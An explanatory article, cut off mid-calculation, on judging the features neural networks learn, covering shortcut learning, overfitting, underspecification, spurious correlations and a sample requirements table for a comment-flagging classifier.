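# Judging the Features a Neural Network Learns: Overfitting, Wrong Reasons and Sound but Unexpected Results

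## Features, test data and the four possible verdicts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow", by passing numbers through a series of layers. A designer collects examples, attaches the right answer (the label) to each, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, without anyone writing down the rule that connects inputs to outputs. The designer usually has an idea of what the network should respond to, such as the shape of a cow. The finished network may respond to something else, such as the grass under the cow, and still get nearly every photograph right, so someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

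### How learned features replaced hand-built ones

In supervised learning, a network is trained on labelled examples. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that govern how each layer transforms its input, start at random values. The network makes a prediction for a training example, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats with more examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, name four things that together determine which solutions are easy to learn: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. The designer's intention has an effect only as far as it is built into one of these four.

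Older systems left less room for surprise because engineers wrote code to extract the features they thought useful, such as edges or colour counts, and the learning part only had to weigh them. This changed in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that the Computer History Museum, in *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), credits with starting today's prevailing approach to AI. AlexNet became known for its results on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. *Shortcuts*, a popular article in The Gradient by several of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, explains that the prevalent methods of the time still used handcrafted features, and that the learned weights of a deep network coped far better with the variety of the images. Engineers no longer chose the features, so they had to find out which ones a network had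 learned.

### The basic terms

A feature is a property of the input that a decision rule can use, such as an animal's outline, its texture, the background behind it, or the presence of the word "not" in a sentence. An intended feature is one the designer expected or wanted the network to use. A learned feature is one the trained network uses, intended or not.

Researchers who study the insides of networks also use "feature" for something within the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure within the network's internal numbers that tracks a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the word more broadly, to any subspace of those numbers, meaningful or not. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property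 of the picture and "encoding" for whatever represents that property inside the network.

Those internal numbers are the activations, the values that a layer produces for one particular input. If $x$ is the input and $f^{(l)}$ is the operation of layer $l$, the activations are computed layer by layer as $a^{(0)} = x$ and $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, and those of the last layer are the output. After training, the weights are the same for every input, but the activations depend on the input and can therefore carry information about it.

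In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that helps explain the data but is not recorded in it. The useful kind here is the descriptive latent variable, which describes an example without being its label, such as the background of a photograph, the length of a text or the hospital that took an X-ray. People can annotate it by hand or infer it afterwards. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on each hospital's pneumonia rate. The drop in accuracy would be hard to explain without the variable "hospital". The essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* mentions a broader use for inferring such variables: checking that the concepts an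 AI system learns match the ones its designer intended.

Two kinds of test recur in this subject. A same-source test, which the technical literature calls an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, uses unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, the designer shuffles the whole collection and sets part of it aside before training. A changed-conditions test uses examples in which the usual link between a suspected cue and the label no longer holds, such as cows on a beach. It is one kind of out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test.

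### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues used a toy problem to show why one kind of test cannot replace the other. They trained a small, fully connected three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore separate the two classes without error: go by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location.

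The network learned to rely on the objects' location, whereas people go by shape. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the experimenters placed the objects elsewhere.

Using location was not a mistake on the network's part, because nothing in the training pictures favours shape. According to The Gradient article, both are valid solutions under that set-up, so there was no reason to expect one over the other. Location may have been easy to learn because the network can detect it by subtracting the brightness of the top left and bottom right quarters from that of the other two and checking the sign of the result. This is a single weighted sum of pixels, the simplest thing such a network can compute, whereas recognising a star's outline wherever it appears takes much more computation. Counting white pixels is also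 a weighted sum, however, so this kind of simplicity doesn't explain why the network used location instead of the pixel count. Architecture matters too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, is by design unable to use location in this way.

The table shows what each candidate rule would do on four sets of pictures. It also includes two bad rules for comparison, one that answers "star" whenever it detects a white pixel and one that only looks up the exact training pictures.

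| Rule | Training pictures | Same-source test | Locations randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | guessing | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Look up the exact training picture | correct | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Count white pixels | correct | correct | correct | fails |
| Location | correct | correct | fails | correct |
| Shape | correct | correct | correct | correct |

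The same-source column cannot distinguish the last three rules, however many pictures the designer collects. A changed-conditions test detects reliance on a cue only if it disrupts that cue. If the designer had suspected pixel counting and randomised the sizes, the location rule would still have passed.

### The nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues generalize from this example with a diagram of nested sets. The largest set contains all possible decision rules, most of which are useless, like the white-pixel detector at the top of the table. The next set contains the rules that give the right answers on the training data, and the one inside it contains the rules that also pass a test on data from the same source. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which still works when conditions change.

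An overfitted rule, such as the look-up rule, solves the training data but fails the same-source test because it has fitted accidents of the sample, whereas a shortcut passes that test and fails when conditions change. A larger sample from the same source tends to cure overfitting, since accidents average out, but it does not make the network less likely to learn a shortcut. For example, if every cow in the training images stands on grass, adding a million more images of cows on grass will not help. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

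AI agents can have the same problem as small image networks. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined agents that learn through trial and reward when to use a tool. The agents could learn to choose a tool because of superficial wording in the request, whether or not the task needed it. This habit largely disappeared when the correlation between the wording and the task in training fell below about 80 per cent.

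Shortcuts have turned out to be harder to define exactly than the drawing suggests. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but no such extra information once the system is in use. This definition suits many practical cases, where the intended feature is noisy and the shortcut supplies the missing information. It does not fit the stars and moons, because their shape already determines the label, so location adds nothing even in training and would not count as spurious. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still lacks a unified formal definition, and argues that any definition has to compare features with one another.

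A designer cannot tell from the training data alone which feature is the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), drawing on earlier work, explains that two different causal models can produce exactly the same training distribution but differ in which feature will stay reliable. For example, stars could be defined by their points or by where they hang, and the training pictures would look the same in either case. The designer therefore needs outside information, such as notes on the background of each example or knowledge of the subject.

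### What the scheme leaves out

The drawing has one rule at its centre and shows the other rules that pass a same-source test as shortcuts that will fail elsewhere. It has no place for a rule that passes every test the designer cares about but is not the one the designer intended. Geirhos and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that which solution counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They add that in medicine one may want to improve on human performance, in which case agreement with the human rule is the wrong target.

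*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network, often so slightly that people notice nothing. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural images well. When they instead removed the fragile features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. So the features behind the errors predicted the true labels in fresh data, even though people cannot see them. This counts against the usual explanation of the errors, which was overfitting.

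Buckner warns against concluding that such features must be real properties of the objects. They may instead be artifacts, a third category between signal and noise. A viewer can learn from a lens flare where the light sources are, for example, even though the flare is partly a product of the camera. In Buckner's view, whether something counts as an artifact depends on the purpose of the investigation. Geirhos and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning. The two readings are closer than they look, and much of the difference depends on whether a system has to withstand tampering. A car that reads road signs plainly does, but a program that sorts an archive of old photographs may not.

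### Four verdicts

Judging a learned solution therefore takes stated requirements as well as tests. These requirements cover how accurate the system must be, the range of conditions it must handle, and any other constraints, since a designer may prefer one feature to another for reasons besides accuracy. A solution that meets these requirements is legitimate, even if it relies on features the designer did not expect or prefer.

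A network that has learned features other than those its designer intended can receive one of four verdicts. It is *overfitted* if it does well on the training examples but clearly worse on new ones from the same source. It is *right for the wrong reasons* if it does well on new examples from that source but fails under changed conditions that the task has to cover. The result is *inferior but legitimate* if the network meets the requirements with features that are poorer than the intended ones, perhaps a little less accurate or harder to explain. The result is *better than expected* if the unexpected features meet the requirements better than the intended ones would have.

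The verdict on a rule can depend on where the network is used. The network that counts white pixels is right for the wrong reasons if it will be used on stars and moons of all sizes. If the pictures instead come from one factory camera and the objects never vary in size, the count meets the requirement, though the designer might still have preferred shape, which would still work if the product changed. If that camera is badly out of focus, the count may beat the shape rule, because blur destroys outlines but leaves the total amount of white almost unchanged. Real networks also mix features, and one network can fit two verdicts at once, for instance if it memorises its rare examples and uses the background for the common ones.

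### Seeing which features a network uses

All of this assumes that the designer knows what the network has learned, and experts have been wrong about that. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues wrote that standard image networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. The evidence included pictures of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28 per cent when they shuffled small patches of the image, which broke up local shape. The older claim that networks largely ignore overall shape held up better. When they shuffled larger patches, which disturbs mainly the global outline, the network kept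 83 per cent.

Besides altering the input, researchers have several ways of looking inside:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether they can read off a given property, such as the hospital an X-ray came from.
- An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an input that most influence the output.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that a person can put a name to each item.
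- Erasure, also known as amnesic probing, deletes the information about one property from the activations and measures how much the network's performance suffers.

A successful probe shows that a network has encoded a property, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues list inferring use from a probe among the inappropriate uses of probing. An X-ray network's activations might perfectly encode which hospital an image came from, even if the network never uses that information for the diagnosis. Erasing the property from the activations is a better test of use, provided the experiment has a control. Deleting any information may reduce performance, so the drop has to exceed the one caused by deleting the same amount of random information, as *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains.

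## Why a designer may prefer one feature to another

Probes and erasure can show that a network uses the background of a picture, but not whether that is a fault. The designer needs a standard to judge this, preferably one written down before anyone looks at the network. Once people know which feature a network uses, and that its accuracy is good, they can easily find a reason to call the feature acceptable.

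The statistical definition of a spurious correlation is a poor guide for prediction. It counts a correlation as spurious if it is not causal, so that the two variables go together only by chance or because of a third. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are both affected by the phase of the moon. Moonlight does not move the sea, but a program that predicted tides from it might do fairly well, and the link is unlikely to break. Causes are also hard to establish from a fixed collection of photographs, because the usual way is to change one variable and watch the other, and a fixed collection does not allow that.

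### What researchers object to

Bell and Wang studied what machine-learning researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. They searched the academic database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They removed irrelevant and low-quality papers from a random sample of 200, which left 49, and added 16 often-cited works from the bibliographies. Each of them coded these 65 papers independently, then they compared their readings and agreed on a list of codes. They and a research assistant screened the other 513 papers and applied the codes to the 222 they kept, looking for reasons that did not fit the list.

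The literature's reasons for preferring one feature to another fell under four headings. Of the 287 papers, 126 (44 per cent) appealed to generalizability, 104 (36 per cent) to relevance, 80 (28 per cent) to harmfulness and 53 (18 per cent) to human-likeness. A paper could count under more than one heading. Only 12 papers (4 per cent) relied on an explicit causal definition.

These figures describe what researchers write, and the search terms favour papers by researchers who had already decided that a correlation was bad. The figures also don't rank the grounds by importance. Harm may be the main concern for a program that screens job applicants but hardly matter for one that sorts bolts.

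### Relevance

A designer may want a network to use only features that are relevant to the task. A standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, in which a network has to separate waterbirds from landbirds and most of the birds appear against a matching background of water or land. Researchers usually treat the background as irrelevant. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between an input feature and the label as spurious if the feature is outside a set that someone has first named as relevant. If the designer instead wanted to classify the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one, even though the pictures and labels could stay the same.

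A list of labels is not enough to tell whether a feature is relevant. Bell and Wang show this with an ImageNet picture of an angler posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. The dataset has a label for the tench but none for the angler, so only the fish counts as relevant, although the photographer is unlikely to have described it as just a picture of a fish. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists background, texture and secondary objects as examples of "non-essential" features without naming a task for which they are non-essential. That list would be a poor guide for a designer in some fields. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did, and that networks for medical images relied more on colour.

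The source of an irrelevant correlation also matters. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so the link between waterbirds and water will persist to some degree in new photographs. But if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, that link is an accident of how someone collected the data, and the designer has no reason to expect it elsewhere.

### Generalizability

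The most common reason to consider a feature bad is that it stops predicting the label on new data. This is also the easiest reason to turn into a test. For instance, a network trained on photographs of objects might be tested on sketches of them. But Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which new data a feature should generalize to, and they argue that the requirement is impossible to meet without such a limit.

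Bell and Wang's argument borrows from Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no method is best on every possible problem. Any given correlation fails in some possible distributions, so if a feature had to work in all of them, every correlation would be spurious. For example, if there are two labels and a rule is right on 95 per cent of the pictures, swapping all the labels makes it right on only 5 per cent. A designer may want to exclude this case, since relabelling a cow does not make it a camel, but must then say which changes count. Arjovsky and colleagues, whom they discuss, admit only changes that leave the cause of the label intact. This restriction is sensible, but it requires a causal model, which people almost never have. Others ask for "natural" shifts, and then have to decide whether natural means another city or another continent.

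Even a named population can be too broad. Across many benchmarks, networks that do better on a same-source test also tend to do better on data from new sources, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that shortcuts are rare in practice. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the new data for subsets in which the pattern reverses. They trained 1,800 networks on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on the same-source test had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. An algorithm had picked those images to make the correlation negative, so the team checked the result on networks not used in the selection. Such subsets vary a lot in size,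 and in a collection of sketches the largest covered 6 per cent. A requirement for a medical network should therefore name the groups of patients for whom it has to work, as well as the hospital.

### Harmfulness

Designers should avoid some features even when they are relevant and reliable. Bell and Wang's clearest case is software that detects toxic comments. Minority groups attract a great deal of online abuse, so a mention of such a group is a real and stable sign that a comment may be toxic. But a filter that uses this sign will also flag harmless comments in which people say they are gay. More data from the same websites would not help, because it would only confirm the correlation.

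To test a network on this ground, the designer must choose between forbidding a feature and forbidding a result. For example, about 95 per cent of the blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are women, and networks trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a clue. Such a network violates a ban on any use of gender, but it may not violate a ban on significant harm, since Bell and Wang doubt that this correlation does much harm. Forbidding a feature may also be ineffective, because a network can infer gender or race from other parts of the input.

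Designers cannot settle some of these choices with data. Most nurses in the world are women, and an image generator that draws nearly all nurses as women reflects that fact but also reinforces a stereotype. Whether it should depict the world as it is or as it might be is a value judgment, and someone has to make it before anyone can set a pass mark for a test.

### Human-likeness: for and against

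Geirhos and colleagues gave this reason when they objected that a rule based on texture alone fails to capture object recognition as people understand it. One argument for it is that human vision copes with a great variety of conditions, so a network that resembles it may do the same. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports some experimental support from work at Google DeepMind. The work began with a game in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks picked the cat because of its background colour and texture. The researchers trained one network on human choices, used it to generate millions of similar choices, and trained other networks on those. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, learned new categories better from a single image,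 and made more reliable decisions when the type of image changed.

Those networks learned from people how to group things, such as animals with animals and food with food. This is a looser resemblance to people than using the same cues in a picture, but it may be more useful. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no significant correlation between how closely the parts of an image that networks rely on match where people look and how easily people can understand the networks' features. Organising features by broad human categories seemed to matter more.

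One argument against preferring the features people use is that networks may be more accurate without them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared 84 networks with records of the image regions that people find important, and agreement with people worsened as accuracy on ImageNet rose. The trend is not inevitable, because additional training on the human records produced networks that were both accurate and much closer to people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) examined performance on distorted pictures and concluded that where a network holds up better than people do, it uses features that people ignore or give less weight. In those cases, a designer who insisted on human features would give up the network's advantage.

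The conflict that Geirhos and colleagues noted in medicine, between resembling people and outdoing them, is common. Bell and Wang point out that many projects explicitly aim for better-than-human results. A network limited to the cues radiologists already use could still beat them by applying those cues more consistently, but not by finding a sign they have never noticed.

It is also hard to know what people do. The claim that people go by shape and networks by texture comes from an experiment in which the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that this nudged them towards shape. In their own test, scrambling local shape reduced accuracy most for both people and networks, though people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy, far more than a standard network did. Bell and Wang add that vision may differ between societies. The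 best-known evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, supposedly most of all to people who grew up among buildings with square corners. That explanation is still disputed. Amir and Firestone (2025) challenge it in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, partly because the illusion also works with curved lines, or with dots and no lines at all, as Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* mentions. A designer who requires a network to work "as people do" has to say which people, and whether the network must match their answers, their mistakes, their sense of what is similar or the places they look.

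### Underspecification

Accuracy often cannot settle a designer's choice of features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs $\beta = 0.5$, $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally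 well. But the model predicts that about 23 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 40 per cent with the second.

Networks have millions of unknowns, and training with the same data and code can produce networks that behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet pictures the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its pixelated one. The team also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. These all scored between 0.87 and 0.90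 on the standard test but relied on a gender stereotype to very different degrees. The correlation between their associations of professions with gender and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Underspecification differs from the case in which a bad feature improves accuracy on the data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe to be cancerous, and the marks can reflect something the doctor knows that the rest of the image doesn't show. The most accurate network on such data has to use the ink, so every training run will tend to have the same fault. Under underspecification, the runs differ in which features they learn, and a network with the preferred features may be just as accurate as the others. Retraining a few times with new seeds helps a designer tell which problem is present.

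Later work looks at individual cases rather than average scores. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-imaging networks in groups of 50. Networks within a group differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. In their main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two of the networks from the best in their group. Yet the diagnosis depended on the choice of network in 1.2 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and architecture. The high figure comes from breast ultrasound, where accuracy within one group differed by up to 16 per cent. The tests failed to separate good networks from bad ones there partly because the test set was too small.

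Networks can also give the same answer for different reasons. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks and compared attribution maps for pairs that gave the same answer to the same input. Networks with similar accuracy often gave weight to different parts of the input. Attribution maps are indirect evidence of how a network computes its answer, and the team does not claim to have shown that the networks compute their answers differently.

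The problem may be smaller in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that when larger language models were trained from different random seeds, their word predictions grew more alike again late in training, while those of small models never did. But the BERT experiment shows that models with similar predictions on ordinary text can still have different features.

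### Reasons that remain when accuracy is equal

Researchers call a group of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. A model $f$ belongs to the set if its error $L(f)$ is at most $L^* + \epsilon$, where $L^*$ is the lowest error and $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. The designer can choose among the models in the set on grounds other than accuracy.

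A designer may prefer features that make a decision easier to explain to the person it affects. If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would grant, the applicant has good reason to ask why the bank used the first. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes this problem with a phrase from Black, Raghavan and Barocas, a "crisis of justifiability". A bank whose model uses income and missed payments can at least tell the applicant what to dispute or change, which it cannot do if the decision rests on a faint pattern across hundreds of purchases.

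A designer may also prefer one feature to another to reduce discrimination. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), on software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, describes methods that search a Rashomon set, a group of models with nearly equal accuracy, for less discriminatory models. Where such a model exists, accuracy does not justify using a more discriminatory one. Legal duties can also support this choice. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes using disagreement between models to assess how well a system performs for each individual under the European Union's AI law. This need not take much computation. In one experiment, a small and varied set of models gave nearly the same estimates as a set of about two million.

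A system is auditable if an outsider can check how it reaches its decisions. This is easily confused with reaching them the way a person would. Anyone can verify a rule that identifies a star by counting white pixels, even though no person recognises stars that way. An auditor may well prefer this rule to a more human one that is hard to find among millions of weights.

When a designer chooses among otherwise equal training runs, the one that looks best may have been lucky. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's output. For handwritten digits, random seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6 per cent. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1 per cent. A designer who picks a run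 for its good behaviour should therefore check it again on fresh data.

### The designer's expectation as a prior

So far the designer has been the judge. On the opposing view, the designer's idea of the right feature is only a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence, and enough data should overrule it. Bayes' rule gives the exact form. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

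Suppose a designer gives odds of 9 to 1 that shape is a better guide than colour to whether a skin lesion is malignant. Assume for simplicity that when the two cues disagree, the better one is right 80 per cent of the time. The designer then collects ten lesions on which they disagree, and colour is right in seven. The data favour colour by a factor of $(0.8/0.2)^{7-3} = 256$, so these ten cases are enough to reverse the designer's view, with odds of about 28 to 1 for colour.

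Some evidence from experience supports this view. Burgert and colleagues found that useful cues differ between fields, so expectations formed in one field may not hold in another. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* divides the information about the label into four parts: what only the core feature carries, what only the supposedly spurious feature carries, what both carry, and what appears only when a classifier combines them. Depending on the dataset, the best classifier may need the core feature, the spurious one or both, or either one may be enough.

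But the calculation also shows when more data cannot change the designer's odds. If shape and colour agree on every lesion in the collection, both hypotheses predict the data equally well, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many such lesions the designer adds. Underspecified training leaves designers in much the same position, with only the prior to rely on. The rule also does not apply to preferences based on harm. Evidence that gender predicts who gets hired does not count against a decision to ignore gender, because that decision is not a prediction. It therefore makes sense for designers to be ready to revise their expectations about relevance and generalization, but to change prohibitions only by a deliberate decision.

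### A specification for one task

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the behaviour expected of a model as a contract, worded so that a test can show whether the model violates it. The contract below, with illustrative figures, is for a program that flags reader comments on a news site for human moderators.

| Subject | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flag comments that attack a person or group. The label is the majority verdict of three trained moderators. | Other moderators relabel a sample. |
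| Accuracy | Catch at least 85 per cent of attacks and flag at most 5 per cent of harmless comments. | Same-source test |
| Range | Meet both figures on next year's comments, in every section of the site. Other sites and languages do not count. | Test on later comments, section by section. |
| Forbidden features | The author's name and posting history, even if they predict attacks. | The designer leaves them out of the input. |
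| Harm | For each group on a written list, flag harmless comments that mention it at most 1 percentage point more often than other harmless comments. | Compare the rates, and swap one group's name for another. |
| Human-likeness | Agree with the moderators' verdicts. The program need not use their cues. | Covered by the accuracy test |
| Stability | Ten runs with different seeds all meet the requirements above and disagree on at most 3 per cent of comments. | Retrain and compare. |
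| Appeal | An author can ask a second moderator to decide, who must cite a rule of the site. | An editor reviews a sample of appeals. |
| Unexpected features | Acceptable if the program meets every other requirement. | The designer records them for the next revision. |

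## When a worse feature is still a legitimate result

A designer may call a learned feature worse than the intended one because it predicts the label less accurately. The feature may also predict well on familiar data but fail when the location changes or someone tampers slightly with the input, or it may predict well but mean nothing to people. A network that uses any of these features can still meet its requirements. If it doesn't, the designer has to know whether to fix the data, the learning procedure or the specification. For example, collecting more photographs won't help if training doesn't pick up the best feature in the photographs the designer already has.

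### A less predictive feature

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network can come to rely on the less accurate of two features, even though training rewards accuracy. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The second half carried a hard feature, which needs at least one intermediate layer and agreed with the label in 90 per cent of examples. They varied how often the easy feature agreed with the label, from 50 per cent (chance) to 100 per cent, and trained small networks on 256 examples at each setting. They then tested the networks on strings in which only one of the two features still predicted the label.

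The networks could learn the hard feature, since they relied on it when the easy one was close to useless. But when the easy feature was right 80 per cent of the time, they already relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard one was right more often.

The same researchers also trained image networks on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. A simple classifier could also read colour most easily from the activations of an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. A designer can therefore probe an untrained network to predict, with little computation, what it may learn.

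Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain such preferences by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity alone would justify, such as filling a large part of the picture. To vary the two separately, the team generated artificial data from a core feature $z_c$ and a potential shortcut $z_s$. Each is a number that tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign gives the right class. The network receives only a mixture of the two, spread over 100 input values:

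$$x = \alpha_c w_c z_c + \alpha_s w_s z_s$$

Here $w_c$ and $w_s$ are random directions, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_s$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

In each training set of 3,200 examples, the core feature predicted the correct label 90 per cent of the time. When the shortcut was just as predictive but more available, the networks relied more on it than on the core feature. When it was much more available, they could do so even if it was less predictive. In one series, the shortcut predicted the correct label 85 per cent of the time and was 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature. The bias towards the shortcut grew as the team added layers to the network.

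Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, because it carries a little information that the core feature lacks. The team compared each network with the statistically ideal classifier and counted only reliance beyond the ideal classifier's as bias. With their settings and an 85 per cent shortcut, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. It is right about 91 per cent of the time, less than one percentage point more often than it would be without the shortcut.

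Networks that only compute weighted sums showed little bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The team also proved a version of this result for an idealised two-layer network. If $\mu$ is the distance of a class average from zero, in standard deviations, the nonlinear network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c .$$

A feature that is 90 per cent predictive has $\mu = 1.28$ and one that is 85 per cent predictive has $\mu = 1.04$, so the less predictive feature would need to be only about 1.24 times as strong in the input for the network to favour it. This is a rough guide, since the proof assumes that examples of the same class differ very little.

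The effect also appears in photographs. The team trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of background or removed the background's colour.

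In all these cases the learning procedure is at fault, because the data contained the better feature and the specified goal was accuracy. More data of the same sort would not obviously help, but a change that makes the easy feature less available might. The result can still be legitimate. If a machine that sorts parts has to be right 80 per cent of the time, a feature that is right 85 per cent of the time is good enough, and the designer may prefer it if the better feature needs a larger and slower network. But the designer can't claim that the data contained no better feature. To check whether it did, the designer can train a second network on data in which the easy feature no longer predicts the label, and see whether it does better than the first.

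### Two features that training cannot tell apart

Often the intended feature and the learned one predict the training labels equally well, and availability alone determines which one the network learns. In one experiment, a small language model learned to separate Spanish passages containing computer code from English passages without code. When it was then given English passages with code and Spanish passages without it, the model sorted them by language. The experimenters repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and found that they could rate each feature's strength with a single number, much like a chess rating. The difference between two features' ratings predicted which one the model would follow in 92 per cent of pairs not used to calculate the ratings.

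The strongest features included the language of a passage and odd spellings, while the weakest included whether it contained falsehoods or harmful advice. A detector of false statements trained on examples that also differ in tone may well learn to detect tone instead.

As with the stars and moons, the problem is in the data, because nothing in them favours the intended feature. Whether the result is legitimate depends on how often the two features will give different answers in use. If the system will only ever receive code in Spanish, sorting by language is good enough.

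### A feature that works only at some sites

A cue can even be more accurate than the intended feature on familiar data and still be the more fragile of the two. In that case the designer can calculate which is better. Suppose a network examines scans from many clinics to decide whether patients are ill. The intended feature, the look of the tissue, gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time everywhere. A context cue, such as the type of scanner, gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time at familiar clinics but only 50 per cent at new ones. If new clinics supply a share $p$ of the cases, the accuracy of the cue is

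$$0.95(1-p) + 0.50p = 0.95 - 0.45p .$$

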